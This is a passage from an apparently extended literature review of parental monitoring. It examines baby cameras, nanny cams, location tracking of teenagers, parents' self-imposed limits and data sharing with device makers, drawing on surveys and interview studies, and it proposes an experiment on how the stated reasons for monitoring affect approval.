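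Few respondents (7.9%) wanted to keep monitoring secret from a partner, about the same share as for a child. But they were more likely to give a partner a say, with 62.4% willing to discuss the monitoring with a partner and 43.2% with a child. Parents were more inclined than partners to announce it without discussion.

The sample included parents of newborns and parents of 25-year-olds, and the published results don't separate them. Some of the parents who would skip the conversation may have been thinking of a baby too young to discuss a camera. If so, the figures make parents of teenagers look more secretive than they are. Parents may also be less open in practice than their answers to a hypothetical question suggest, and 21.1% of them said they had looked through a child's phone without permission at least once.

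Care can also be a reason for secrecy. One American mother interviewed in *They Didn't Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids* (Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues, 2025) had deliberately not told her nanny about the cameras because she thought that telling her would put the child's safety at risk. But more of the parents in that study thought a camera that everyone knows about would prevent abuse, whereas a hidden one could only record it.

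### What sellers say about care

Researchers have coined several terms for well-intentioned monitoring. Leaver (2017), in *Intimate surveillance*, studied devices that babies wear and parents who post about their babies online. Leaver had earlier defined the term as the purposeful and usually well-intentioned watching of young people by parents, guardians, friends and others. Deborah Lupton's term "caring dataveillance", from a 2020 study of pregnancy and parenting apps, describes mothers collecting data about their children as part of looking after them. Both researchers acknowledge the good intentions, but Leaver also shares the concern that parents who opt out will look careless once people see monitoring as a "necessary culture of care".

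Baby wearables show how this might happen. Leaver and Nansen (2017) argue in *Infancy Online* that the makers hint at medical uses, but because the devices lack medical certification, they promise "peace of mind" instead. Parents with large online followings repeat the phrase in paid posts.

Stark and Levy extend the argument from babies to the whole family with their idea of a "normalized duty of care". In *How technology turns consumers into spies* (Lefkowitz, 2018), Levy explained the sales technique: "Consumers are sold a sense of anxiety about the world." Levy accepts that some of this anxiety has a factual basis. Marketers then try to make surveillance "warm and fuzzy", which Levy considers dangerous because children who grow up without privacy at home may come to accept not having it elsewhere.

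Current marketing supports some of this, though it relies on reassurance as much as fear. Nanit makes a camera that points down at a cot and analyses the baby's sleep. In a press release about two new executives, Nanit (2026) describes its purpose as helping parents "better understand their children" and introduces its new head of product as a "mom of two". *Nanit Pro is a Smart Baby Monitor That Eases Early Parenting Stress* (Mahas, 2026) cites the company's own parent report, in which nearly 70% of mothers say that live video helps them step away and trust other people with the baby. This presents the camera as a way to care for the mother as well as the baby. Because the figure comes from the seller, it is better evidence of how cameras are marketed than of what they do for mothers.

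Companies didn't invent parental worry. Parents looked in on sleeping children long before they could buy cameras to do it, and companies that sell those cameras have an obvious reason to appeal to that worry. Even hostile critics tend to concede that the worry existed before the products. Real Life's *Family Scanning* calls the need to know whether a child is safe "perfectly natural" and argues that this makes the surveillance look innocent. Amanda Kimberg, a psychiatrist at Duke Health, told Romper's *The Surveillance State For Babies* that nearly all parents of newborns feel some anxiety, and that these products can take advantage of it.

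So the critics and the parents who buy cameras largely agree that parents care, but they disagree about whether caring is a good enough reason to buy and keep using a particular product. The motive is largely the parents' own. If sellers had created it, exposing the sales pitch would remove most of the case for the camera. As it is, parents still have to ask whether a camera is a sensible way to act on that motive.

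Monitoring that starts for a sincere reason can also grow beyond it. The New York Times' *Welcome to the Age of Smart Baby Monitors* (2026) opens with a parent who bought a Nanit camera just to check on a daughter by phone. The app now gives the family a daily "sleep efficiency" score from 0 to 100 and a count of how often she needed them in the night. Nanit has raised $50 million to expand its use of AI, and it plans to track speech, language and motor skills and to stay in children's bedrooms into early adolescence, according to a passage of the article quoted in Schneier's *Spyware for Babies* (2026). A parent could then have a camera over a 12-year-old's bed without ever having decided to put one there. Wanting to know that a baby is breathing is a good reason for a camera in a nursery, but it doesn't justify one in a 12-year-old's bedroom.

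This literature has no evidence that the advertising works. Critics have read the advertisements closely, but that can't show how parents who saw them differ from parents who didn't. The closest evidence in the Flemish survey is the item on contemporary parenthood. It was the third most important reason, at 3.62 out of 5, so a fair number of parents seem to feel that monitoring is what parents do now. They could have got that idea from advertisements or from other parents. Only 90 of the 322 respondents had a smart camera or doorbell, so not having one was still normal in Flanders in 2022.

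### When the camera also films a nanny

In many homes, a camera that watches a small child also watches the nanny. Nannies can therefore describe what it is like to live with monitoring that parents describe as care, which small children are too young to do.

In 2019, Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed 25 nannies, au pairs and babysitters in the United States, and 16 parents who employed other childcare workers. Twenty-two of the workers interviewed had worked in a home with an indoor camera. Fifteen of the parents had an indoor camera at home, but the researchers had excluded parents with no smart devices.

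Several parents firmly distinguished checking on the child from watching the nanny. One said her main purpose was "my ability to check in on my daughter", not really to see what the nanny was doing. The nannies mostly saw little difference between making sure the kids were all right and making sure the nanny was doing her job, unless the parents had been very clear that they just missed their children while at work. That is understandable, because a parent who sees the baby crying on the video also sees what the nanny does about it.

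The two groups disagreed in a similar way about feedback. A mother who noticed that the nanny hadn't cut up the grapes might remind her through the camera, which the mother saw as helpful. Nannies tended to see frequent comments like this as micromanagement, and some had left jobs over it.

Nannies judged cameras partly by their purpose. They had few objections to cameras at the front door, which they assumed were for burglars, and they sympathised with parents who wanted to see a child's first steps. They were more uneasy about a camera in the kitchen if nobody had told them what it was for. They objected more to being misled about a camera's purpose than to a purpose they disliked. One nanny said that if parents had cameras for security and then used them to spy on her, "that's worse just because it's not completely honest."

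Accepting the reason for monitoring didn't always make people comfortable, either. Another nanny said, "I understand it's a safety thing, I get it", but added that she still knew she wouldn't like being recorded. The UK domestic workers in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) also wanted more than good intentions. They wanted to know about the cameras, and one asked for a break area that the devices couldn't reach without the workers' consent.

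None of this shows what would happen if parents changed only their explanation. Parents who explain the camera on the first day are probably more considerate in other ways, and the nanny may be responding to that too. Homes also differed in where the camera was and how often the parents looked.

Like a nanny, a 15-year-old is old enough to mind a camera but has little power to remove it. Some nannies didn't ask about cameras for fear of seeming to have something to hide, and parents took their silence to mean they didn't mind. The same misunderstanding could easily arise with a teenager. But the comparison is limited, because a nanny can resign and the parents aren't raising her. The researchers also didn't interview any of the children.

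The nanny's presence can also lead parents to monitor the child more. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) says that people use the risk posed by paid carers to justify more monitoring of the person being cared for. Its main example is the nursing home, where families install cameras because they fear abuse by staff, although relatives commit most elder abuse. The families then end up watching their own parent all day. A nanny camera could work the same way, since parents who bought it to watch the nanny will still have it when the child is older and the nanny has left, and it will then record only the child.

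### Testing the words themselves

None of the studies above randomly assigned people different reasons for the same monitoring. Surveys that measure attitudes can't show whether the stated reason changes people's judgments. For example, *A matter of child monitoring* (Alkhalifah and Bukar, 2026) found that family values helped predict how well 388 Saudi parents thought phone control apps suited their needs, while child tracking did not. But the study didn't show any parents a version of the apps without the family values.

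Researchers could build on the simple comparison between keeping kids safe and keeping kids in. Every participant would read about a camera in the hallway that recognises a child, saves clips and sends the parent an alert when the child comes or goes. At random, the text would give one of four reasons:

- care: the parents want to know that the child is safe
- discipline: the parents want to make sure the child keeps to the house rules
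- convenience: the parents want to stop ringing home to ask who is in
- no reason at all

Without the last version, a difference between care and discipline would be ambiguous, because describing the camera as care might make people more favourable, or describing it as discipline might make them less favourable.

The child would be 7 in half of the stories and 15 in the rest. In half of the stories for each age, the child would know about the camera. That makes 16 versions, and each participant would read one. Participants would rate how acceptable the monitoring was and say whether they would do it themselves. Both parents and teenagers should take part, since wording that reassures parents might irritate teenagers.

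Everything else has to stay the same across versions. The word "safe" suggests a danger that "house rules" does not, so all versions should describe the same street and a child with the same record of behaviour. Readers may also assume that a caring parent looks less often than a strict one. If the text doesn't say how often the parents look and what they do with the clips, people in the care group could approve because they imagine gentler monitoring, not because the monitoring is described as care.

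Researchers would need about 390 people per reason, or roughly 1,570 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in ratings of a fifth of a standard deviation between the care wording and no reason, at the usual 5% significance level. An effect of that size is small but would interest a camera company. It would be more interesting to test whether the care wording has a different effect when the child is 7 than when the child is 15, but detecting a difference of the same size between those two effects would take about four times as many people.

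If care wording raised approval for the 7-year-old but not for the 15-year-old, that would suggest that people consider whether the wording fits what a child of that age needs. If it made people accept a camera that a 15-year-old didn't know about, that would support the concerns of Leaver and of Stark and Levy. If the wording barely changed approval, the large Flemish gap between children and partners would look more like a judgment about the relationship than a response to a flattering description.

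A useful second step would be to tell participants that the parents used a clip to punish the child for coming home late, then ask them to rate the camera again. Ratings would probably fall in every group. Based on what the nanny said about dishonesty, they should fall most among people who had read that the camera was there to keep the child safe.

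## What limits do parents set on themselves and on the companies?

Parents who monitor a child because they care still have to decide which rooms the camera can see, when it is on, and who else has access to the footage. In the studies that ask about this, parents are less willing to give up monitoring in situations that frighten them. They have fewer ways to limit companies, and mostly do so when they buy, by avoiding a brand, keeping the camera off the internet or not having one at all.

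### Five families with autistic children

*Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (October 2026) examines such limits most closely. In June and July that year, the researchers interviewed five mothers of autistic children aged 8 to 11 in China, and they also collected posts from two Chinese social media platforms. Some of these mothers had reasons for monitoring that most parents of children that age don't have. For example, one boy had little awareness of traffic and sometimes walked straight towards whatever he liked.

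Another mother went to see a film after her daughter had fallen asleep. When an alert told her that the girl was awake and had left the bedroom, she immediately contacted her by voice, then by video, and drove home. The system worked as she had hoped. It let her go out, as long as she watched her phone and stayed near enough to drive back, but it didn't make her daughter safer than if she had been in the next room.

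The researchers call this arrangement "monitored independence". The child gets further away from the parent, who keeps enough information and contact to step in. A location watch also let the mother of the boy who didn't notice traffic stay further behind him. He was so set on going out alone that he would shout "Mom, don't follow me!" when he saw her. In one of the posts, a parent described a five-year-old who went out with a watch and used it to report buying ice cream or riding a bus.

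The term is useful because it describes a case where more monitoring gave a child more freedom of movement, which a simple scale from safety to privacy would miss. But if the boy's mother would have let him go alone without the watch, it added monitoring and no independence. The researchers also see an unresolved problem of power, since the adult still decides when to watch and when to intervene.

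The boy's mother knew that the watch tracked his location all the time, but said that without it "I do not feel at ease." She had him wear it to school and when he went out, but generally didn't force him to at home. The family had no cameras in the bedroom or bathroom. Her limits matched her fear of the road quite closely.

In another family, a boy turns his back, covers the camera, or demands that his mother turn it off when he notices it pointing at him. She said he can't fully explain why he objects. She considers the camera part of keeping him safe, but she turns it off for a while when he clearly objects.

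Children can refuse some devices more easily than others. When the mother of the boy with the watch rang it several times in a row, the vibration bothered him so much that he took it off and threw it. She could then neither locate nor reach him, and she no longer calls repeatedly. A watch works only if the child wears it, so a child who hates it can almost veto it, while a camera on a high shelf works without the child's cooperation.

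Five interviews can show that some parents do these things and how they reason about them, but not how many do. The researchers recruited mothers who had already used smart home devices, through notices on the platform Xiaohongshu, so they would have missed most families who want nothing to do with the technology. They didn't interview any children, and the account of the boy covering the lens comes from his mother. The posts don't show how many parents do these things either. Only 47 of the 76 Xiaohongshu posts the researchers kept were explicitly about autism, and another 245 from Weibo served only as a comparison with families in general. Parents are also probably more likely to post about a child who blocks the camera than about one who ignores it.

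### Rooms, ages and occasions

British parents get similar advice from The Independent, which tells buyers of indoor security cameras to keep them out of bathrooms and bedrooms, with a possible exception for a young child's bedroom, where a baby monitor has an obvious purpose. Some North American parents in *Child Safety in the Smart Home* (Sun, Zou and colleagues, 2021) also kept cameras out of their children's bedrooms, but because they were worried about hackers. So a mother who wants to give her son some privacy from her and a father who fears hackers can end up with the same rule. They might disagree if a more secure camera became available, because it would remove only the father's reason.

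Parents seem to put off deciding when the exception for young children should end. Sun and colleagues interviewed 23 parents between June and August 2020, 18 in the United States and five in Canada, most of them with children under 12. Many expected to change their rules for smart home devices once the children were teenagers, but few had worked out how. One, whose children were two and four, expected complaints about parental controls and said "we'll deal with that as we come to it." Another imagined asking their child, as a teenager, whether it was time for a separate Amazon account, so that the child's questions to the smart speaker would no longer go to a parent's account.

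Parents who postpone the decision may never make it. In the Mott Poll (2026) of 1,542 US parents with an adult child aged 18 to 25, only half said they had given that child the option to opt out of location tracking.

Other parents limit when they check their children's location. A 2022 article in The Conversation described interviews with 16 parents who tracked their children's phones and 16 teenagers whose parents tracked them. Some parents checked the location only as a last resort, when the child hadn't answered a call. One mother usually preferred to wait for her daughter to ring. But one father thought that since the tool existed, every parent had a responsibility to use it.

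Looking only after a warning is close to what one mother in the workbook study proposed for her own camera. This takes self-restraint, which is hardest for a parent who is already worried. Estonian parents told media researcher Marit Napp that they had caught themselves checking a child's location several times an hour, almost without thinking. They considered this unnecessary surveillance (Napp, 2023, *The communicative construction of families*).

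A simpler device can remove the temptation to keep checking. Dungey mentions radio tags, first used in Japan in 2004, that parents could attach to a school bag to get a message with the exact time the child reached the school gate. The parent learns the one thing they were worried about and has nothing more to check. A door sensor at home could work similarly if it reported only the child's return from school.

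Parents also choose which types of data to look at, though few seem to avoid monitoring altogether. *Tracking Teens*, a study of 525 Dutch pairs of parents and adolescents, asked about location, school activities and finances, and 99.6% of the parents tracked at least one. That figure counts parents who only check on schoolwork the same as those who follow a child's phone all day.

### Parents who track and parents who refuse

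The studies that compare parents who use monitoring with parents who refuse it are about location tracking, not home cameras. They are still the best evidence on how the two groups differ.

Napp's research, part of it with Andra Siibak, covered 29 Estonian parents and 20 children aged 8 to 13 between November 2019 and April 2020. Parents sorted 38 statements about tracking on a scale from −5 (most disagree) to +5 (most agree), and children sorted 28. The analysis compared the whole rankings of the 20 children and of 20 of the parents, and grouped people whose rankings were similar. This method works well for finding distinct points of view in a small sample, but it can't establish how common each one is.

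The researchers sorted the parents into three types: the Tech-Trusting Parent, the Cautious Parent and the Careful Authoritarian Parent. Even the cautious ones were tracking their children, because the researchers recruited only families who already did so and whose children knew about it. The types therefore leave out parents who had considered tracking and decided against it.

The children also fell into three types. Compliant children didn't feel that tracking took away control over their private information, while privacy-sensitive children had reservations. Autonomous children thought parents shouldn't track a child without discussing it first. Many families hadn't had that discussion. One parent said tracking had been on "by default" since the child's first phone, and most of the children had never raised the subject or tried to avoid being tracked. Napp found that both parents and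 children could regard tracking as a parent's right.

In many of these families, the child could also look up the parents' location, which makes the arrangement more equal. This would be difficult to copy with an indoor camera, since it doesn't show a parent who is at work. The University of Melbourne's *Tracking kids*, a research project on trackers and phones, also concerned families who use the technology to see how far from home a parent is.

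That project led to a survey of 112 parents of children aged 5 to 18, which Mavoa, Coghlan and Nansen (2023) published as *It's About Safety Not Snooping*. Some parents defended location tracking as good for the child's wellbeing and organising family life. Some opposed it because it goes against a child's independence and freedom to choose. Others saw it as care and objected to the word "surveillance". Individual parents were sometimes ambivalent, so they don't divide neatly into supporters and opponents.

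Some parents also keep tracking their children when they know the children dislike it. The New Daily (2019) reported a survey by Australia's Royal Children's Hospital in which 31% of the parents who tracked their children electronically said it made the children uncomfortable. Most said they tracked them to feel more comfortable about the children's safety.

The largest study of parents who don't track is an older one, *A case study of non-adoption* (Vasalou, Oostveen and Joinson, 2012), which surveyed 920 parents in the UK. Only 1.7% used location tracking with their children and 16% were in favour of it, according to the summary in *The non-adoption of location-tracking in the family* (Nova, 2012). More than a third didn't know that the technology existed, so they can't be counted as having refused it.

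Parents who opposed tracking valued trust and wanted their children to direct their own lives. They also said they already had reliable ways of keeping their children safe, so they didn't need tracking. Those in favour talked about security, peace of mind and reducing uncertainty. The two groups therefore disagreed partly about values and partly about whether tracking was necessary. A parent who refuses tracking because a phone call seems enough may value safety just as much as one who uses it.

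Vasalou and colleagues also suggested designs in which children choose when to report their location to their parents, as people did with friends on "check-in" apps at the time. This would probably appeal most to parents and children who already trust each other, since a teenager who has gone somewhere forbidden is unlikely to check in from there.

Tracking has since become common. Scientific American's *How GPS Tracking of Teens 24/7 Impacts Parent-Child Relationships* cites a 2023 study in which about half of US parents said they follow their adolescents with location apps. The British and American figures cover different countries and ages, so they don't measure the change precisely, but a jump from under 2% to about half is too large for those differences alone to explain. Parents in 2012 mostly had to seek out a tracking service, whereas many phones now come with one.

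Parents who refuse to track their children now have to resist something their friends use. In Romper's *The parents who refuse to track their kids*, one mother, Lepucki, says she and her husband are strict about phones and the internet but try to be less protective of their son out in the world. He can call her on his flip phone, but she doesn't really know where he is. She doesn't want him "living in a parental police state", though she admits that not knowing can make her uncomfortable.

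Her discomfort sounds much like that of the Chinese mother who couldn't be at ease without the watch, but the two respond to it differently. Their children also differ, since the Chinese mother's son walks into traffic and Lepucki doesn't describe a child who does that. A mother in Revealing Reality's *The digital umbilical* falls somewhere in between. She said she would advise other parents to delete their tracking app, but "I wouldn't be able to do it myself." Another mother there would like to let her child go out and be free, but thought she might be nervous partly because she had got used to tracking.

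These are a few people whom journalists and researchers chose to quote. But if they are typical, it is harder to stop monitoring a child than never to start, and parents who try a tracker or a camera "just for now" may keep using it for longer than they expect.

### What parents let companies have

The company that makes or runs a device may also receive data about the child. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation*, Apthorpe, Varghese and Feamster (2019) asked 195 US parents of children under 13 what data sharing they would accept from connected toys and other children's devices, including a smart watch and a combined smart speaker and baby monitor. The researchers used the theory of contextual integrity to write 1,056 descriptions of data leaving a device. A typical description might be of a doll telling its manufacturer when it is used, on condition that the company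 keeps the information secure.

Parents rated descriptions of data collection from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). Some descriptions attached a condition to the collection, and most of these conditions came from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the US law on companies' use of data about children under 13. Parents mostly found the collection unacceptable when it had no condition attached. Adding a condition from the law raised the average rating by 0.73 points. Parents of all ages generally accepted data collection to protect a child's safety but mostly rejected it for advertising. They accepted data going to the manufacturer more readily than to another company.

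Conditions about notice and consent scored 0.43 points higher than conditions about confidentiality and security. This is a little surprising, since consent doesn't protect data from hackers. Perhaps parents take security for granted and see permission as something extra. In these questions, the device's "owner", meaning the parent, gave the permission, so the result shows that parents like companies to ask for their permission. The survey didn't test whether parents would want anyone to ask the child.

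Not every form of notice helped. When the only condition was that the company's privacy policy allowed the collection, ratings were 0.53 points lower than for the other conditions about notice and consent. Apthorpe and colleagues put this down to a general distrust of privacy policies, which are long and difficult even for experts. One parent in the study by Sun and colleagues said they were "probably one of the nine people in the world" who read them.

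Parents who had heard of COPPA rated data collection 0.75 points more acceptable on average than parents who hadn't. The researchers worry that the law gives these parents a false sense of security, because many products violate it. Only about six parents rated each description, so the survey is more useful for finding broad patterns than for judging a single case, such as video from a baby monitor.

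Parents may still buy devices that do things they call unacceptable in surveys. Nearly everyone Sun and colleagues interviewed had a smart speaker, and most seemed aware of the privacy risks and put up with them. One parent said companies could obviously use the data for advertising, but didn't think this put anybody in danger. The Chinese mothers' views varied even more. One worried that platforms might keep or leak recordings of her son in distress, another thought handing over data was unavoidable if she used the device, and a third had never considered that a speaker might record the family.

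The Estonian parents were the least concerned. They knew that companies could use their tracking data and that outsiders might get hold of it, but they generally saw almost no threat. Many also thought that privacy meant little to younger children, although some of the children understood the risks well. Napp notes that Estonians are among the most relaxed people in Europe about digital privacy, so parents elsewhere may well be more worried.

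Parents who want to limit a company's access don't have an easy choice. Consumer Reports says middling data privacy scores are common among the top-rated security cameras in its tests. One model it recommends, from Lorex, records to a memory card and has no subscription, but its privacy score is also middling.

### Hacked cameras and what parents did about them

In December 2019, a stranger spoke to an eight-year-old girl in Mississippi through a Ring camera that her parents had installed in her bedroom days earlier. Ring blamed a wave of such incidents on customers reusing passwords from other services. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of failing to protect accounts against such attacks. It also alleged that Ring had given staff far too much access to customers' videos, and that one employee had watched thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms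 and bathrooms. Ring denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $5.8 million.

Other children's products have had similar problems. The New Daily reported that a security researcher released a video in which someone who had hacked his six-year-old daughter's tracking watch spoke to her while she wore it, apparently as a demonstration rather than an attack. Apthorpe and colleagues report that the toy maker VTech lost the personal information of more than six million children, and that Germany banned children's smart watches and a talking doll over security and spying concerns.

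The best evidence that such cases change parents' behaviour comes from interviews that Sun and colleagues conducted in the summer after the Ring incidents. They deliberately left "safety" undefined, and parents brought up physical dangers as well as digital ones. A robot vacuum had run over one girl's toes. Another parent feared that a nine-year-old could tell the smart speaker to turn up the water heater while somebody was showering. With cameras, parents mainly feared that a stranger would watch or speak to the child.

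| Parent | What worried them | What they did | Did this reduce what the parent could see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 7-year-old | News of strangers "doing terrible things" through cameras | Had no cameras at all | Yes |
| Has children aged 2 and 4 | News reports and distrust of tech companies | Kept one camera offline, with video on a hard drive, and none in the child's room | Only in the child's room |
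| Has a 4-year-old | "Horror stories" about hacked Motorola baby monitors | Avoided that brand | No |
| Has children aged 7 and 9 | Security breaches at Ring | Avoided that brand | No |
| Has children aged 7 months, 5 and 7 | Someone yelling through the camera | Taught the children to unplug it | Only if a child unplugs it |

Avoiding a brand is the mildest of these responses. It protects a child from one company's mistakes, but the parent can still watch just as much through another company's camera. The parent with no cameras gave up the most, though they also called the hacking news "another brick in the wall", which suggests they were already inclined against having cameras.

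Sun and colleagues conclude that news reports heavily influenced some parents' objections to internet-connected cameras. This is plausible, but the evidence is parents' own explanations for their choices, and people can credit a news story with a decision they would have made anyway. Most of these parents also considered themselves good with technology, and each owned at least three types of smart home device. Less confident parents might not know how to keep a camera offline. A stronger test would compare how many parents bought, moved or removed cameras before and after a widely reported hack.

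News of this kind clearly doesn't reach or worry everyone. The Ring incidents were in the American news the same winter that Napp interviewed the Estonian parents who saw almost no threat from outsiders. Part of the difference may be the device, since a stranger watching a child sleep is probably more frightening than a stranger seeing the child's location on a map.

Parents also disagreed about whether to tell their children. The parent of the four-year-old thought it would hurt him to learn that his house, the place where he felt safe, "could potentially turn against him." The parent who taught the children to unplug the camera gave them a way to protect themselves when no adult is in the room, though they could also use it one day to stop a parent from watching them.

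## Where do parents and teenagers disagree?

*Intruders Versus Intrusiveness* (Ur, Jung and Schechter, 2014) is the closest anyone has come to trying out a curfew detector on parents and teenagers. It reports interviews with 13 teenagers and 11 parents about internet-connected locks and cameras at the entrance to a home. These systems keep an audit log of who in the family came in or went out, either as text alone or with a photograph attached to each record. All the parents wanted photographs, while most of the teenagers preferred text or no log at all.

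### A photograph or a line of text

Teenagers who accept a text log are already letting their parents know when they came home, so some of them objected mainly to the picture. An entry such as "Maya, 23:10" shows whether Maya kept her curfew. A photograph also shows who walked her home, what she was wearing, and whether she had been crying or was unsteady on her feet. A parent who worries about drinking wants to see those details, which Maya probably wants to keep private.

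Parents can also want the photograph because they worry about burglars. A lock with separate codes records only whose code someone typed, so an entry under Maya's name could be Maya, a friend she gave the code to, or a burglar who watched her type it. A photograph would show who it was. But a parent who sincerely wants photographs because of burglars would still get a picture of their daughter every time she comes home.

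Ur and colleagues tried to explain these attitudes by looking at people's parenting philosophies, concerns, and existing monitoring. *Managing Expectations* (Blackwell, Gardiner and Schoenebeck, 2016) describes one common approach from earlier research, in which parents set rules, check whether the child keeps them, and punish the child who doesn't. For these parents, a log with photographs is a better way to do the checking they already do. Other parents rely more on what their children tell them, and the paper cites evidence that parents get more information this way, and more accurate information. These parents have less use for a log, and might worry that it would give a teenager less reason to talk.

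But all 11 parents wanted the photographs. A parent's philosophy may affect what they do with a log more than whether they want one.

The follow-up study fits that guess. Ur and colleagues had 19 parents configure a lock and camera system online. The parents thought the system might be installed in their own home, so their choices are more informative than opinions about a drawing. All 19 chose to monitor their children, through either real-time notifications or unrestricted access to the logs. The notifications work much like a curfew detector, since the phone buzzes when the door opens. Unrestricted access is more like the searchable history on a modern camera.

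Even if these parents had been a random sample, all 19 agreeing would still be consistent with up to about 15% of parents refusing, at the usual 95% confidence limit. People who take part in a study of smart locks are also probably keener on them than most. Because the parents chose the settings, the result doesn't show what a family would have agreed on together.

Ur and colleagues also discussed how to design logs that protect the home with less loss of privacy. *thoughts on privacy*, an element14 community post about a project to build key hooks that log who is home, quotes two of their ideas. One is to put the log on a website that parents have to visit, instead of sending them notifications. The other is to show less precise times, so that a teenager with an 11 p.m. curfew is listed as coming home "around 11 PM" instead of at "11:13:42 PM".

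Rounding the time is a clever idea because it restores some of the leeway that exact times remove from a curfew. It barely affects safety, since parents don't worry about a difference of 13 minutes. But a parent who wants to enforce an eleven o'clock curfew to the minute would turn the rounding off.

The same post describes a risk for parents who refuse any such compromise. A teenager who wants some privacy might avoid the log by wedging the back door open or leaving a window unlatched, and the house could then be easier to burgle than it was with an ordinary lock.

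### What counts as private

Cranor, Durity and colleagues (2014) interviewed 10 teenagers and 10 parents of teenagers for *Parents' and Teens' Perspectives on Privacy In a Technology-Filled World*. Both groups generally thought that teenagers need some privacy from their parents, and that respecting it shows trust and helps teenagers become independent.

Parents and teenagers disagreed once they discussed specific possessions. Parents commonly felt that none of their children's possessions should be ethically exempt from monitoring, while the teenagers felt strongly that their phones, and especially their text messages, were private.

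The parents' two views can be compatible, because someone can believe they have a right to open any drawer in the house and still think it better to leave most of them shut. On this view, a teenager's privacy is something a parent grants and can take back if there is a reason. A teenager is more likely to see it as already theirs. This difference might never come up when things are calm, but it would matter a great deal if a parent decided there was a reason to take that privacy back.

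Blackwell and colleagues summarise research on why such arguments are hard to settle. Parents tend to see a question of right and wrong, or of ordinary social rules, where teenagers see a personal choice. Parents also think their teenagers have a greater duty to tell them things than the teenagers think they have. The parent could therefore see the 23:10 entry as a broken rule, while Maya sees it as a matter of who she spends her evenings with.

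Most parents told Cranor and colleagues that they thought about privacy similarly in the physical and digital worlds, while half the teenagers said they thought about the two differently. The researchers describe parents who based decisions on false analogies with the physical world or on outdated assumptions. A parent could easily draw such a false analogy with a home camera, by thinking of a camera in the hallway as much the same as standing there. But a camera can let the parent watch unseen and replay the recording later.

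Parents and children may even disagree about whether they have discussed something. In late 2014, Blackwell and colleagues interviewed 19 parents and 23 children aged 10 to 17, from 18 families in a medium-sized US city. Parents said they communicated with their children about technology, but the children said their parents only told them what to avoid. The interviews were about phones and social media rather than monitoring, but the finding is a reason to be careful with the answers of the Flemish parents who said they would discuss monitoring with their child. Some of those children might say their parents only told them about it.

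### Arguments over cameras

Few researchers have recorded what happens when a teenager objects to a camera already installed at home. One case comes from *You, Me, and IoT*, which combined 13 interviews with the survey of 508 adults in the United States. A 53-year-old mother with one child had about six cameras in the main areas of her home, mostly for security. As her son became a teenager, he began to call them an invasion of privacy. She described "an ongoing conflict even though that's not the intent of it".

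The mother says her son has grown up while the cameras have stayed the same. When he complains, she says they are there because of burglars, but he could believe her and still mind that she can watch him cross the living room. Unlike the autistic boy in *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* who covers the lens, this teenager can explain exactly why he objects, yet he and his mother keep having the same argument.

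Another interviewee, a 21-year-old woman, said her brothers threw a party so loud that nobody heard the doorbell, and the doorbell's camera gave her parents "a nice snapshot" of her boyfriend bringing in about ten pizzas. Nobody had set up a curfew rule or looked for evidence. Parents who own a camera for visitors will sometimes catch their children by accident and then have to decide whether to mention it.

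The survey gives a rough idea of how common such trouble is. Disagreements about monitoring were reported by 46 people (9%), while 78 (15%) said they had used connected devices to monitor somebody's behaviour and 45 (9%) said somebody at home had monitored theirs this way. The gap between the last two figures may partly exist because every respondent was an adult, so the survey could count a parent who monitored a 14-year-old but not the 14-year-old.

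The 9% is also a share of all households with a connected device, which for most people meant a games console or a smart TV. Only 13% of respondents had a smart security camera, and 36% lived with a child. The share could be much higher among families with both a camera and a teenager, but the published figures don't separate them.

About half the respondents (49%) said connected devices had improved relationships at home, while 23% said the devices had caused any disagreements. When people disagreed, they most often discussed appropriate use. Others changed the settings or agreed not to use certain features. Teenagers can join in the discussion, but they usually need a parent to change the settings.

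### What Dutch teenagers accept

For reasonably reliable numbers on teenagers' own views, we have to turn to research on digital tracking rather than home monitoring. *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances* (Boele, Bülow and Keijsers, 2026) is a fuller report on the 525 Dutch parent-adolescent pairs behind *Tracking Teens*. Both members of each pair answered the survey in October 2024. The adolescents were 11 to 18 years old, averaging 14, and most of the parents were mothers. The study did not cover home cameras.

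Nearly all of the parents (96.4%) said they checked school information such as grades, homework or attendance, and 90.1% said they looked at the money in their child's bank account. Fewer (65.7%) said they tracked their child's location. About 29% of all the parents did this at least several times a week, including 3.4% who did it several times a day, while another 21% did it only a few times a year.

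The adolescents rated whether it was "not okay", "okay a little" or "totally okay" for their parents to monitor their location, school and money. About a quarter said location tracking was not okay. They accepted it clearly less than tracking of school or money, which they rated about the same. The similar ratings for school and money are slightly surprising, because earlier research suggested that teenagers regard their finances as more personal than school. Perhaps they think it's fair for parents to look at an account they pay into.

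The question was whether parents may track at all, so a teenager who accepts one check during a late train journey could give the same answer as one who accepts ten checks a day. But frequency matters to teenagers, and in an earlier report by the same Dutch team, only 10% of them thought it acceptable for parents to check their location several times a day.

Parents also tracked older adolescents' location slightly more often than younger adolescents', but they tracked school more often for the younger group. Boele and colleagues suggest that parents worry more about whereabouts once a child spends more time away from home. That is understandable, but it means location tracking increases just as teenagers expect more freedom.

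Adolescents are becoming more accepting of tracking. Boele and colleagues compared these families with 175 pairs they had surveyed in 2019 and, after adjusting for age, sex and education, found that parents in 2024 tracked location more often and adolescents found it more acceptable. Acceptance of financial tracking also rose, but by much less. The two surveys covered different families, and the earlier group was small, so the size of the change is uncertain. A 14-year-old in the later survey was nine in 2019 and may have been tracked since getting their first phone. People often stop minding things they grew up with, as Levy feared.

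Boele and colleagues also tested what was associated with more frequent tracking. The table shows the results for location tracking, on scales where 0 means no association.

| Measure | Association with frequent location tracking | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Overprotection, as the parent reported it | 0.18 | Yes |
| Overprotection, as the adolescent reported it | 0.06 | No |
| Parent's view of the world as dangerous | 0.17 | Yes |
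| Parent's anxiety about separation | 0.13 | Yes |
| Parent's difficulty in tolerating uncertainty | 0.10 | Yes |
| Parent's general anxiety | 0.03 | No |
| Adolescent's depressive symptoms | 0.07 | No |
| Adolescent's anxiety symptoms | 0.00 | No |
| Adolescent's frustrated need for autonomy | −0.05 | No |

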